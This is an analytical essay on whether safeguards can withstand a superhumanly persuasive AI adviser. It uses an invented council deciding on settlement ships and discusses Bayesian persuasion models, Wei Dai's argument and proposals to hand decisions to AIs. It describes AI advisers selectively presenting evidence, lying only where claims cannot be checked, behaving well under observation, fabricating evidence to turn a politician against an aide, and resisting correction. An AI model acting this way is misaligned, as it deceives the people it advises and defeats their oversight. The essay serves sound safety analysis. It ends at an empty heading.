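# Whether any safeguard can withstand a superhumanly persuasive AI adviser

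## What the question asks: advisers, persuasion and safeguards

An AI adviser is an AI system that people consult before they form a judgment or make a decision. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) wrote in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* that such systems could become counsellors, and that people might even turn to them when making long-term plans or choosing life goals. Reliance on AI advice may also be self-reinforcing. *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that if AI speeds up events, people may need AI advice just to follow them, and those who rely on it most may gain outsized influence. But an adviser worth consulting on a hard question knows something the person asking does not, and that person often cannot check the answer independently. If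 the adviser is also far better at persuasion than people are at noticing it, people may be unable to tell good advice from bad. External safeguards might still protect them, or perhaps only the adviser's own values could.

In an invented case, a council of twelve people has a year to decide whether to launch the first fleet of self-replicating settlement ships toward other stars. Nobody can recall the ships once they leave, and every settlement will live under a charter that the council has to write now. The members talk to an AI adviser almost daily. It summarises research, models the effects of each draft charter, answers objections, and helps individual members work out what they care about. At the end of the year, the council votes ten to two to launch.

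The adviser influenced that vote, as the council wanted it to. The worry is steering, which means moving people's conclusions toward an outcome the adviser favours, whether or not they notice. An adviser favours an outcome, in this sense, if its outputs push toward it over many conversations, perhaps because something in its training rewarded that. This need not imply anything about an inner life. If the adviser steered the council, the ten members who voted to launch might still describe the decision as their own and give decent reasons for it.

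### The long reflection

The council is a small version of an older proposal called the long reflection, a period in which humanity works out what it values before it takes irreversible steps. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord made the idea well known. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* collects suggested lengths from centuries to millions of years. In 2018, MacAskill imagined perhaps ten billion people debating for 10,000 years.

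As Ord remembers it, the original plan did not include a superhuman adviser. Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026) lists being easy to manipulate among the flaws that make humans unready to build powerful AI. In a reply, Ord wrote that he had meant the reflection to come before superintelligence and ideally to last thousands of years. People would use narrower and safer tools, like Wikipedia or theorem provers, and would delay only radical technologies and choices. His examples were superintelligence itself and humans spreading through the galaxy, and the council's launch is a choice of the same kind.

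The economist Robin Hanson doubts that anyone could hold such a line. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* excerpts his argument that many small, correlated local choices add up within decades to changes that are too hard to reverse, and that preventing this for centuries would take far more intrusive global coordination than preventing a nuclear war. Ord answers that neither he nor MacAskill proposed banning all new choices. That seems a fair reply to the charge that their proposal is excessive, but it doesn't address Hanson's point about gradual change. An adviser that nudged millions of people year after year could change what humanity values without any council voting on it.

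AI advisers became central to this question when the proposed period of moral reflection got shorter. By 2026, Stefan Torges writes in Forethought's *ForeWord*, thinkers in the field took seriously a reflection of weeks or months, reasoning that AI would speed up moral thought along with everything else. Torges thinks this conflates learning with what he calls becoming. In learning, there is a fact to get right, and a much better-informed AI can help enormously. Becoming means changing what one values and how one decides. Being told that you would value X after a thousand years of thought does not make you value X now, and there are many ways to idealise a person's reflection, none of them privileged. He concludes that the reflection can be finished in months only if people hand almost all of it to AI systems.

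One of his footnotes is relevant to steering. Suppose the adviser predicts a member's eventual choice and tells her the prediction. The prediction is accurate only if it remains true after she hears it. There may be no such prediction, for instance because she defies any forecast about her, and then the adviser cannot truthfully tell her what she will choose. There may be exactly one, in which case either she would have chosen that way anyway or hearing it caused the choice. Or there may be several. For example, she would grow cynical if told she will, but generous if told that instead. The adviser can then choose her future by choosing which true prediction to tell her.

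### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

From here on, persuasion means changing what someone believes, values or does through communication, by fair or unfair means. Some philosophers use the word only for fair means. Jones and Bergen (2024) prefer the broad sense in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by language models, partly because people or systems instructed to change someone's mind tend to mix fair and unfair means. They call persuasion rational when it works openly, through reason and evidence, so that the person can see why her view changed and endorse the change.

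Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's reasoning. Jones and Bergen add that it is covert, and they define deception as manipulation that works by creating false beliefs. An adviser could therefore manipulate someone without deceiving them. For example, it might learn that one member is lonely, give her more attention than anyone else does, and respond with noticeable warmth whenever she speaks in favor of the launch, all without leading her to believe anything false about the ships.

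None of this requires anyone to plan it. Burtell and Woodside, in *Artificial Influence* (2023), define AI persuasion without reference to intent, and one of their cases shows why. In 2022 Google asked an engineer, Blake Lemoine, to check whether its conversational model LaMDA used discriminatory language. He became convinced that it was sentient, though Google had never wanted it to persuade anyone of that. Intent still matters when choosing a safeguard. Jones and Bergen separate incidental falsehoods from "strategic deception", where a system can give true answers but gives misleading ones when its incentives or instructions favour them. Spot checks will tend to catch a system that errs at random, but they are a weaker test of one whose errors depend on whether anybody is checking.

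Letting the adviser talk freely and checking every statement it makes is an obvious safeguard, but it is not sufficient. Suppose forty careful studies exist of isolated communities that began with a fixed charter. The charter held for generations in twenty of them and decayed in the other twenty. Suppose also that each result is independent and modest evidence: a "held" result is twice as likely if charters are generally stable as if they are not, and a "decayed" result is half as likely. Each "held" result then doubles the odds that charters are generally stable, and each "decayed" result halves them. Someone who began at even odds and saw all forty results should therefore stay at even odds.

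The adviser's briefing accurately describes eight of the studies in which the charter held and mentions no other studies. A member who takes the eight for a fair sample multiplies her odds by 2⁸, or 256, and ends up about 99.6 per cent confident that charters are stable. A fact-checker confirms that all eight studies are real and correctly reported.

She made a wrong assumption about how the adviser chose the studies. If she had known that it would produce eight favourable studies whatever the rest of the record contained, the briefing would hardly have changed her mind. She could demand all forty, but the council faces many thousands of considerations over a year, and it wants an adviser mainly to choose among them. Jones and Bergen themselves give the selective use of facts as a case where there may be no clear line between rational persuasion and manipulation. They also note that a conversational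 system can withhold information until it knows how a particular person will react to it, and can shape which options that person appears to have.

Questions can also persuade without making any factual claims. Burtell and Woodside imagine a chatbot companion that asks its user whether he watched a political debate and what he thought of it, then steers the conversation toward doubts about one candidate.

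### Two families of protection

Structural safeguards are arrangements meant to keep advice safe whatever the adviser wants. The council has several to choose from.

The council could restrict the adviser to low-bandwidth output, meaning answers of a few bits, such as yes or no or a choice from a fixed list. A one-bit answer leaves no room for rhetoric, though it still matters a great deal if the question is whether to launch. The council could also hire a rival adviser and reward it for finding what the first left out, which in the charter example means the twenty studies of decay. A judge, either a person or a weaker AI system, must then decide whether to accept an adviser's claim. Members could build their own resilience by writing down their views before each session, learning the common tricks, and spending some weeks out of contact. Finally, the council could use self-binding, which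 means restricting its later choices in advance because it expects its later judgment to be impaired or influenced. Before the adviser's first briefing, it might resolve that a launch needs ten votes on two occasions a year apart, and that no argument, however good it sounds at the time, will justify a charter without an amendment clause.

These safeguards are attractive because none of them requires anyone to find out the adviser's real goals. But all of them must let some advice through for the adviser to be useful, and whatever they let through can influence the people who receive it.

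The other kind of protection involves making the adviser itself safe. An adviser with trustworthy values would have aims and dispositions that keep it from misleading people even when it could do so undetected. Developers would have to instil these values through training and then verify that the training worked.

Forethought's draft rules for an AI adviser describe "a thoughtful and caring advisor, not a decision-maker", one that does not push users toward a view and that raises its own concerns openly. In a worked example, a legislative aide asks which of a dozen health bills a senator should prioritise, given that the senator wants bills that can pass and that play well in her state. The adviser ranks the bills on those criteria. It then says separately that a pandemic preparedness bill could matter enormously, while acknowledging that the bill probably scores poorly on what the aide asked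 about. A less scrupulous adviser that cared about pandemics could have put the bill in the top three and invented a reason why voters would like it. The senator might end up backing the same bill either way, so looking at outcomes will not distinguish the two advisers.

The note is exploratory and took a couple of days' work. Under one of its rules, an adviser deciding whether to challenge a user's framing should ask whether the user would be thankful for it, now or in hindsight. This is sensible guidance for an adviser that already means well, but it shows the limits of rules, because a sufficiently persuasive adviser can also make the user feel thankful.

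Verifying that an adviser is trustworthy is therefore the harder half of the problem. Good behaviour under observation is weak evidence, since an adviser with other aims would have reason to behave well while people watched. Researchers therefore also examine a model's internal activity, for example with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on that activity to detect a property such as deception. In the Forethought essay, Torges grants that audits may reveal some of the qualities that make an influence trustworthy, but adds that people then need the same discernment to judge the audit.

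A council can use both families at once, and most practical proposals do. Burtell and Woodside considered prohibition, rules that make AI agents identify themselves, AI built to be truthful, and legal remedies, and judged that none would be completely effective. Truthfulness, for example, was not enough in the charter example, where the adviser was truthful in every sentence.

### How large an advantage

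Whether a safeguard holds depends on how persuasive the adviser is. People who argue about this often have quite different adversaries in mind, so this section distinguishes three levels of persuasiveness.

| Level | What the adviser can do | What that would mean for the council |
|---|---|---|
| Measured advantage | Persuade with the edge over skilled humans that experiments have found so far | More members shift, or shift further, than a very good human advocate would manage |
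| Strong advantage | Lead most people, over weeks of contact, to false conclusions they cannot check | Most members end the year sure that charters last, when they do not |
| Unlimited advantage | Bring almost anyone to almost any belief, even in a short exchange | One afternoon's conversation turns a firm opponent of the launch into its sponsor |

Strong advantage is formidable, but its definition leaves gaps that a safeguard might use. It takes weeks to work, so rationing contact could help. It covers conclusions that people cannot check, so breaking a large question into pieces they can check might help. It works on most people but not all, so a rule that gives real weight to two dissenters out of twelve could make use of those who remain unpersuaded.

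Unlimited advantage closes those gaps. Any safeguard that lets people read the adviser's unrestricted prose then fails almost by definition, and the only structural candidates left are tight limits on the output and commitments that the persuaded members cannot undo. (Jones and Bergen define persuasion as influence that a person can in principle resist, so this ability is a borderline case under their definition.) An argument that assumes this level of advantage reaches its conclusion easily, but it needs a separate reason to think the level is attainable. Elon Musk had this level, or something close to it, in mind when he posted in October 2026 that many people would get "one-shotted" by super-persuasive superintelligences and that he might be among them. The word is gaming slang for defeating an opponent with a single attack. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Even He Could Be 'One-Shotted' by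 Super intelligent AI* (2026) stressed that he offered no evidence that such systems exist.

How persuasive an AI could become is an open question, and Jones and Bergen give reasons on both sides. Advertisers, campaigners and propagandists have long refined persuasion, so there may be little left to discover, and AI arguments for opposing views might cancel out. On the other hand, reinforcement learning (training by reward for results) has produced systems that play Go better than their builders. Rewarding a system for changing minds could similarly produce methods that its operators do not understand.

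No one can run a trial on an adviser that does not yet exist, so all the evidence is indirect. A formal model can prove what follows from its assumptions about the adviser's aims and the listener's reasoning, but not that a real council would fit those assumptions. Experiments on people show what particular systems did to particular participants in the time available. They can establish that a persuasive advantage is at least a certain size, but not that it will stay that size. Tests of AI systems have a similar limit, and a more capable system may also recognise that it is being tested. Records of ordinary use cover real decisions, but usually without a comparison group or an agreed right answer. Historical cases of people who bound themselves in advance involve high stakes and long periods, but the persuaders were human. Gabriel and colleagues complained in 2024 of an "evaluation gap",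 because existing methods mostly examined the model alone and revealed little about its interactions with users or the effects on society when many people use such models. Those methods would also reveal little about the council's year with its adviser.

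## The argument that only an adviser with trustworthy values is safe

The case against structural safeguards is short. For the council and its adviser, it goes like this:

1. The adviser can predict and shape the members' judgments better than the members can detect that it is doing so.
2. Every structural safeguard ends in some human judgment. Somebody has to act on the one-bit answer, pick a winner between rival advisers, or decide that last year's rule still applies.
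3. The adviser can influence that judgment too.
4. So no structural safeguard protects the council from an adviser that favours a bad outcome.
5. So the council is safe only if its adviser has trustworthy values.

The first three lines are premises, and the last two are supposed to follow from them. Whether they do depends heavily on how persuasive the adviser is.

### How much persuasion each step requires

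A persuader doesn't have to be superhuman to influence people without their noticing. A competent human lobbyist could have written the briefing on eight favourable charter studies, and a member who took those studies for a fair sample wouldn't have noticed the influence. So the first premise is true in a weak sense even if an AI adviser's persuasive advantage is no larger than the one measured. But the premise doesn't establish how much difference the undetected influence makes.

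Suppose that each of the twelve council members has an even chance of voting to launch if no one steers them, that they vote independently, and that a launch needs ten votes. The launch then passes about 2 per cent of the time. If an adviser raises each member's chance of voting to launch to 60 per cent, it passes about 8 per cent of the time. That is a serious harm when the decision is irreversible, but the voting rule still blocks most attempts. If the adviser raises each member's chance to 90 per cent, the launch passes about 89 per cent of the time. Requiring unanimity would cut that to 28 per cent, but it would obstruct a wise launch just as much. The real figures would probably be worse, because the members talk to one another and to the same adviser, so they would tend to make the same mistakes.

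The second premise is ambiguous about when the human judgment is made. A computer can check a mathematical proof without anyone's judgment, but a person still has to decide that the theorem is the one that matters. Similarly, someone has to judge that it is sensible to require ten votes for a launch on two occasions a year apart. If the council made that judgment before its first briefing, the adviser had no chance to shape it. The argument requires that the adviser can influence the judgment a safeguard depends on, and some safeguards are designed to prevent exactly that. They work only as long as the adviser cannot get the judgment reversed. If seven members can repeal the two-vote rule at any time, the adviser can defeat it by persuading only those seven.

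Influencing each judgment is also different from controlling all of them. A good salesman can influence any customer who walks in and still fail to sell to most of them. So at measured advantage the third premise is true, but it does not follow that every safeguard fails. At strong advantage, that conclusion follows for only some safeguards. Members who must choose between two advisers on whether charters last a thousand years are judging something they cannot check, and doing so after months of contact. A strong persuader does best under these conditions. Safeguards that exploit the limits of strong advantage, such as rationed contact, still have a chance. At unlimited advantage, almost every safeguard fails.

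Even if every safeguard around such an adviser failed, the council could still avoid relying on the adviser's values by not consulting it or by consulting a weaker system. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay written when GPT-3 was a leading language model, begins its list of possible interventions with not building AI that is too competent at persuasion and limiting the time people spend with AI. Ord similarly prefers narrow tools during the long reflection. But anyone who abstains falls behind those who don't, so abstaining may require an agreement among many parties.

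### Wei Dai's asymmetry

Wei Dai made a version of the argument in 2018, and half of it concerns well-intentioned AI systems. He started from a known weakness of machine learning systems, which can perform well on ordinary inputs but fail badly on adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool them) and in situations unlike their training. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be free of the same weakness.

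A helpful AI could make people's values misfire by accident. It might give people power faster than their moral development could keep up, or invent entertainment that is irresistible to part of their motivational system. If it helps a council member work out what she most wants by offering many possibilities and pursuing those that move her most, it comes close to searching for inputs on which her values misfire. And if she asks for the best moral arguments about settling other stars, it may sincerely give her one that is wrong but extremely persuasive.

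Dai also worried about deliberate manipulation, by AIs with their own aims or by AIs working for other people. He thought attackers have an advantage over defenders here, because it is easier to define success for an AI being trained to manipulate. The attacker can check whether the target now accepts the intended value or has begun to act in ways that benefit the attacker. A defender has to separate manipulation from useful information, and it is unclear how to do that. Someone could cut off all outside contact, but would then also stop learning from other people. People who are certain of their values can tell their AIs to block every message that might change them, but this does not work for people who think they still have something to learn.

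*Risks from AI persuasion* roughly calculates how easily a developer could obtain the manipulator's score. With $100 million, a developer could pay people $20 an hour to talk to a system and then report their opinions, which would buy about 30 million ten-minute conversations. But the essay also notes that what people say straight after a conversation may not be what they believe, and that data on lasting changes in belief and action are harder to collect. The asymmetry is therefore clearest for short exchanges about stated opinions. The result that matters for the council is one vote after a year of conversation, and nobody could run 30 million year-long trials. A developer could instead have the system imitate skilled human persuaders, or follow up with people who use an AI companion every day. Attack probably remains easier to train than defence, though by a smaller margin for slow changes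 in values than Dai's general statement suggests.

One AI safety researcher replied to Dai that the analogy with machine errors was weaker than it looked, because people can reason explicitly and know what they know, so they should often notice when a case is strange. He expected quick, intuitive value judgments to go badly wrong in unfamiliar environments, but was less sure that careful reasoning would. He added that human reasoning has worked in environments very different from those in which it evolved, whereas image classifiers fail on pictures that barely differ from their training data.

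Dai partly agreed. He thought explicit reasoning might converge on correct judgments given enough time and friendly company, though perhaps only for the small fraction of people who are especially good at it, but that it is often wrong in the short and medium run. He also agreed that intuition and reasoning check each other, and that people feel confused when the two disagree. But both can err in the same direction, as when someone wants a conclusion to be true, or a person can be so confident in one that it overrides the other. He thought this check was often good enough against human persuaders, with exceptions such as Nazism and cults, but unlikely to hold against much heavier optimisation.

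Another commenter put more faith in instinct, arguing that if a grand theory of society implies killing a whole class of people, a gut feeling that this is wrong is a valuable check. Dai replied with a case where instinct offers little guidance. A computer game accidentally evolves creatures that seem sentient, and the player must decide whether she may shut it down. It is unclear whether it matters if she saves the game first but never intends to resume it, or if identical copies are running elsewhere. Always leaving the game on is not a safe default, because it could waste resources that might do more good. The council's decision has features of both cases. Its members may instinctively object to a charter that sacrifices the first settlers, but instinct is a poor guide to what a settlement should owe its digital inhabitants after 800 years.

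A more basic reply was that it is unclear what it could mean for values to be mistaken. An image classifier errs when it calls a turtle a rifle because there is a fact about what is in the picture, but there seems to be no such outside standard for a person's values. Dai had no formal answer, but his intuition was that values make sense only in a limited range of situations and give essentially random results outside it, and that a random result hardly counts as what a person really values. Someone who rejects that intuition can still object to how a manipulative adviser changed her values, but she can't call the new values wrong.

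People may recognise that their values are misfiring only when it is too late to help. For example, a council member might take two years to recognise a bad argument, when the ships left after one. One commenter left out this possibility in posing a dilemma where people either can recognise the situations in which their values misfire, and so are immune, or cannot, and so have no possible defence.

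### Influence through a record of good advice

A 2026 version of the argument gives eloquence a much smaller role. It assumes AI systems that outperform people at every kind of remote work, and it attributes their influence to a record of being right and control over what people see.

In its main example, an AI wants a politician to believe, falsely, that a trusted aide is undermining her. It tells her so in its usual helpful tone. Over the next month, she receives a think-tank report with fabricated evidence and a stream of messages from constituents, some real and some synthetic. When she asks for the case against the accusation, the AI gives her the weakest counterarguments it can find. She also remembers that the last time she overruled it, on an infrastructure bill, her state ended up paying $40 million for emergency repairs. At no point would she think to resist, because the lie looks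 like all the surprising but true things the AI has told her. This version of the argument requires only that an AI could convince her of a false but ordinary belief about a colleague, not of something absurd, such as that one plus one is three.

A good record is evidence that an adviser is accurate on questions people can check, which is narrower than evidence that it is honest. An adviser that errs at random on 5 per cent of questions has only about a 0.6 per cent chance of getting a hundred checked answers right, so a perfect record nearly rules it out. But an adviser that lies only where nobody can check would get all hundred right, as an honest one would. If the council began at nine to one that its adviser was honest and not strategic in this way, its odds should still be nine to one after a hundred correct answers, or after ten thousand. The council can learn about honesty from the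 record only if it can sometimes check claims that the adviser thought were uncheckable.

One critic of the 2026 version thought "persuasion" was the wrong word for the problem, which is better described as deference to competence. Politicians already depend on technical advisers, many of whom exaggerate the threats in their own field or have political biases. This causes problems but has not destroyed democracies. In the critic's view, things would get much worse if decision-makers could no longer follow events even with the help of opposing advisers, and if doing nothing became catastrophic. They would then have to defer on almost everything, and the practical problem would be how to build strategic advisers that deserve deference.

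The reply was that human advisers have been tolerable because the politicians they advised still did most of the important thinking. The politicians considered what an adviser stood to gain and talked to people who disagreed. An AI that summarises documents, drafts replies and prepares meetings takes over much of that work.

Under the broad definition of persuasion used here, the politician has been persuaded, whatever the source of the AI's influence. But the critic's distinction matters for choosing safeguards. Training people to spot rhetorical tricks would not help the politician, since the AI used hardly any. Independent sources of information might help, and so might a habit of consulting people whose work the AI had not prepared. The distinction also matters for judging evidence, because an experiment in which strangers chat with an AI for ten minutes will tend to miss influence that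 comes from a year of good advice.

### Doubts that superhuman persuasion is possible

Sceptics point to the limits of human persuasion. Most famous politicians rose to power only once or twice, in circumstances that suited them, and few clearly repeated the feat in very different settings. Hypnosis works mainly on people who want it to work. Once salespeople reach a fairly low level of skill, finding the right audience and making many attempts seem to matter more than getting better. From such examples, one sceptic drew the idea of a skill ceiling, a point beyond which more intelligence stops helping. The ceiling is high in chess, where a tiny group of players dominates everyone else, and very low in noughts and crosses. It may be fairly low in persuasion too, because persuasion takes place in a noisy setting among people who adapt and resist.

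Believers answer that a few people do seem to have a gift for persuasion. Each cult leader or great salesman works on only some listeners, but a system that could imitate all of them, and pick the right one for each listener, might work on most people. This argument seems plausible for strong advantage. It supports unlimited advantage much less, since it gives no reason to think that every listener has some persuader who could convince her of anything. Another doubter accepted that an AI could sell him a $50 product, but was sceptical that even a superintelligence could overturn most people's deeply held values with a thread of short posts. It would have an imperfect model of each reader and limited time to search for the right words.

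Evolution gives another reason for doubt. People have long benefited from manipulating others and from resisting manipulation, so *Risks from AI persuasion* expects few easy ways for an untrusted party to change someone's behaviour with a short interaction. As evidence, it cites the little success of MKUltra, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments, and the finding that about 5 per cent of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. The propaganda effects it found were around one or two percentage points of vote share, although most of the interventions that produced them were also small.

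The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues more fully in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are vigilant listeners. He says they compare what they hear with what they already believe, weigh the reasons, and look for signs that the speaker is competent and shares their interests. He reasons that if speakers could routinely exploit listeners, listeners would have evolved to stop listening. He also argues that most propaganda and advertising has little effect on people who were not already inclined to agree.

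Mercier's case gives strong reason to doubt that an adviser could win over a firm opponent in an afternoon. It gives much weaker reason to doubt that the adviser in the 2026 version could persuade people, because vigilant people are supposed to trust good sources. A member who has checked the adviser's competence a hundred times, found its reasons sound and seen it work hard for her is using all the faculties Mercier describes, and they lead her to trust it. Those faculties also developed among human speakers, none of whom could hold twelve intimate conversations at once and remember every word of each.

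*Risks from AI persuasion* makes the same distinction and defines degrees of persuasive ability concretely. At the most demanding level, a person knows that an AI may be lying and can show her fake videos. After talking to it for as long as she likes, she still has about a 50 per cent chance of trusting it above other sources for the next few days. That would be enough for lasting influence if she comes back before the effect wears off. Milder examples are a companion that affects its user's opinions about as much as a charismatic and opinionated partner would, and an assistant so reliable in daily life that its user lets it filter her news.

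The essay gives a 15 per cent chance that, with about $100 million of dedicated effort, the demanding ability becomes feasible at least a year before AI can plan strategically over long periods. It gives 30 per cent each for the companion and the assistant, and calls all of these figures "very made-up". They are also forecasts about the order of events, so 15 per cent is not the chance that such persuasion ever arrives. The ranking is more useful than the numbers. Influence through long acquaintance and usefulness is more likely than the demanding ability, and it falls somewhere between measured and strong advantage. These arguments give no positive reason to expect unlimited advantage from conversation alone.

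### Who checks the values

But if the argument succeeds and every structural safeguard fails, the council should want an adviser with trustworthy values, and it has to find out whether it has one. It can watch how the adviser behaves, commission an audit, or have researchers inspect the system's internals. Each method also depends on people judging correctly that the behaviour was good, that the auditor is competent, or that the internal signals mean what the researchers think they mean. If the adviser can influence any judgment that matters, it can influence these too.

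The premises that imply structural safeguards would fail also imply that a council could not verify an adviser's values. It may still be true that only an adviser with trustworthy values is safe, but this is little help to a council deciding whether to listen, because it could have a safe adviser and no way of knowing it.

Using another AI to check the adviser does not obviously help. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, warns that many plans for making an AI safe depend on helper systems, and that an AI which exploits a helper's weaknesses can end up with the wrong aims. In one respect, AI judges are easier targets than people, because someone with a copy of the judge can try millions of inputs until one works, while a person can't be reset after each attempt.

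The most promising way out is to inspect the adviser before it has spoken to anyone with a say in the decision. People could fix the tests and pass marks before seeing any results, and let a procedure apply them mechanically, so the adviser would have no conversation in which to persuade anyone. It could still influence the outcome by behaving well in the tests, so the tests must measure something it cannot fake. Designing such tests is a narrower and more technical problem than resisting a year of persuasion.

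This reply also works for structural safeguards. If a check of the adviser's values is sound because people carried it out before the first briefing, then a rule about votes can be sound for the same reason. Timing is therefore no reason to trust values over structure, and the original argument doesn't show that only an adviser with trustworthy values is safe.

The two kinds of protection weaken in different ways over time. A check of the adviser's dispositions covers only the adviser as it was when tested. Its developer may later update it, or it may meet situations unlike any in the tests, and the council then has to trust that its good dispositions carry over. A written rule doesn't change in that way, but it covers only what its writers foresaw, and members can reinterpret it. The people who set up either protection may also have relied on earlier AI advisers. A council that asks this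 year's system to help design the tests for next year's still has to trust this year's system, though the problem may be smaller if this year's system is much less persuasive.

Dai's own proposal moves the judgment further out of reach, to idealised people whom no adviser can talk to. He imagined an AI whose final goal refers to the considered views of these people, who could be, for example, detailed computer emulations of humans living together in a safe and familiar virtual world where no powerful outsider can manipulate them. Running such a world may be impractical, so the AI would learn from real people in the meantime. If those people became corrupted, it might later be able to stop relying on them and work out its aims from the idealised group directly. The AI would still have to work out what the group would conclude, and a council member who disagreed could not ask them.

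### Handing the decision over

If human judgment is such a weak barrier, perhaps people should stop making the decisions. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues for roughly that conclusion, but on different grounds. It argues that AIs could be more virtuous than people, better at hard decisions, and fast enough to keep up with events during very rapid AI progress. It adds that these AIs should be reflective, meaning that they do moral philosophy and change their values in response to good arguments. Otherwise they might lock in the moral errors of the early twenty-first century, as ancient Egypt would have locked in its own if it had been able to impose its values on every later society.

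The essay assumes that small moral errors would waste most of the future's potential value, which makes the stakes very large. Its author guesses that a world run on a compromise among reasonable moral theories would have less than a tenth of the value of a world run on the correct one, and that an unguided world would have less than a tenth of the compromise world's value. People could also hand over only some decisions, keeping the solar system while AIs decide what to do with distant galaxies, which most people care about much less. The council might keep control of everything on Earth and let the adviser write the charters.

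One reason the essay gives for a handover is hard to reconcile with the fear of persuasive advisers. The author thinks people would often ignore correct moral advice. If a superintelligence told them that the suffering of wild animals mattered enormously, most probably wouldn't care much. But an adviser with unlimited advantage could make them care, and then nobody would need to take the decision away from them. The two positions are consistent only if a good adviser would refuse to use all of its persuasive power, leaving people free to ignore it. A handover would then bypass the judgment that the adviser's restraint was meant to respect.

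Bentham's Bulldog proposes handing over only to AIs that meet certain conditions. People should first have strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming, either from work on their internals or from consistently friendly behaviour in important situations where they could have misbehaved. The AIs should have stable preferences but remain willing to revise their values. They should do well at philosophy, which people could test with benchmarks and by asking professional philosophers whether the AIs surpass the best humans. They should also prove themselves on lower-stakes decisions, such as running a company, and then go through a period in which people make the major decisions mostly in consultation with them.

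These conditions are sensible, but several are vulnerable to the regress. Philosophers who judge an AI's work better than their own may be judging arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. A strategic adviser would run the company well even if its values were untrustworthy. The essay suggests that people ask the AI whether it has found a real moral truth or just something it favours, once they have some assurance of its philosophical ability. Trusting its answer then depends entirely on that earlier assurance. According to the essay, people will probably be able to verify alignment fairly soon after advanced AI arrives, and can hand over power gradually as their confidence grows. This gradual approach helps if failures at low stakes predict failures at high stakes, but with a strategic adviser they might not.

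*AI strategy given the need for good reflection* takes the idea seriously but is much more hesitant about it. It considers aligning AI with the good rather than with human wishes, partly because skill at moral reflection might be simpler to instil than a full set of human values. But the approach might not fail gracefully, and although training a system to reflect well in easy cases might be straightforward, the author does not know how anyone could be confident that the skill would survive as the system became superintelligent. The essay also suggests moral education as a backup, so that AI systems meant to stay under human control would have some chance of acting well if that control failed. However, a system with moral motives of its own might resist correction when it thinks its overseers are wrong. The author prefers to make many people wiser and better at coordinating first, so that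 any later handover is one they have chosen.

A reflective AI could also fall for a bad argument itself. FAR AI's essay expresses relatively little concern about an AI with good aims that others can exploit, since such a system might improve itself until the weakness is gone. But it also raises the possibility that even superintelligent systems never become robust to adversarial inputs. They might then exploit one another constantly, be held back by something like mutual deterrence, or agree to modify themselves so that none of them would attack. An AI that revises its values whenever it meets a good enough argument would be especially vulnerable in that case, because attackers could exploit the same willingness to change its mind that made it seem suitable as an adviser.

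The first half of Dai's argument applies even to an adviser with good intentions. An adviser with trustworthy values, as defined here, would never mislead the council on purpose, but it could still pass on a mistaken moral argument that it sincerely believed. One commenter thought a well-meaning superintelligence would see this danger and take care to avoid it. Dai replied that care may not be enough if technology advances faster than moral understanding. The adviser would then face choices it did not know how to make for the council, and it would not know how to ask the members without changing their values through its phrasing of the question. A very cautious adviser might do nothing or keep settling for poor options that seemed safe, while a less cautious one might corrupt the members' values despite trying hard not to.

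## Formal models of advice from a party with its own aims

Economists have built mathematical models of how far an adviser can push a listener who knows that the adviser has its own aims. For a listener who reasons correctly, the answer is a definite number. Much of what a council should worry about comes from the ways real listeners differ from that one.

### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the standard example. A judge must convict or acquit a defendant, and she and the prosecutor both start out believing there is a 30 per cent chance that the defendant is guilty. She wants the correct verdict, so she convicts if the chance of guilt reaches 50 per cent. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He cannot lie, because the law makes him report the full outcome of his investigation. But he chooses whom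 to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, and the judge sees these choices.

If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge always acquits. If he runs a perfect investigation, she convicts 30 per cent of the time. His best choice is a flawed investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent, so the judge sees 60 reports that point to guilt, 30 of them about innocent defendants. She knows that half of these reports are wrong, so each of the 60 defendants has exactly a 50 per cent chance of being guilty, and she convicts them all.

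The judge knew that the prosecutor had designed the investigation to get convictions, so nobody has fooled her. But the investigation hasn't made her more accurate. She reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, as she would have by acquitting everyone without hearing any evidence.

### A limit that intelligence does not raise

The prosecutor cannot get convictions in more than 60 per cent of cases, because a correct reasoner's beliefs after seeing a report must average out to the belief she started with. If she expected the report to raise her estimate of guilt on average, she should already have raised it.

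A listener starts with belief *m* in a claim and acts only if her belief reaches a higher threshold, *t*. The adviser gets her to act with probability *p*. Her belief is at least *t* when she acts and at least zero when she doesn't, so her average belief after the advice is at least *p* × *t*. That average equals *m*, so *p* is at most *m*/*t*. For the judge, this limit is 0.3/0.5, or 60 per cent. The adviser reaches it by leaving the listener either exactly at her threshold or certain that the claim is false. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a persuader gains at least as much in their model as in any other form of communication between the same two parties, so letting the prosecutor lie would not get him past 60 per cent.

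Suppose the council's adviser favours a radical moral claim, for instance that filling other star systems with simple, happy minds matters more than anything else the settlers could do. A member gives this a 1 per cent chance of being true and would write the charter around it only if she became 90 per cent sure. Then any adviser, however capable, can get her to act on it at most 0.01/0.9 of the time, or about 1.1 per cent. Even then, she would be right in at least nine out of ten of those cases. (If she doubts that moral claims can be true, she can read the 1 per cent as her chance of accepting the claim after ideal reflection.)

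The formula does not include the adviser's intelligence, so no adviser can have an unlimited advantage over listeners who meet the model's assumptions. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2025) also notes that a persuader never gains by spreading information out over time when the listener updates correctly, so a year of conversation with such a listener would be no more dangerous than a single briefing.

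The limit gives much less protection on close questions. A member who initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that launching is right, and who would vote for it at 60 per cent confidence, could be led to vote for it up to 83 per cent of the time. In the model, the adviser also cannot change what the listener wants, which is a serious omission when people are using an adviser to settle their values. If months of conversation made the member care so much about those happy minds that she would act at 10 per cent confidence, the limit would rise from 1.1 to 10 per cent. If she would act at 1 per cent, the adviser would not need to change her beliefs at all.

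### Claims that nobody can check

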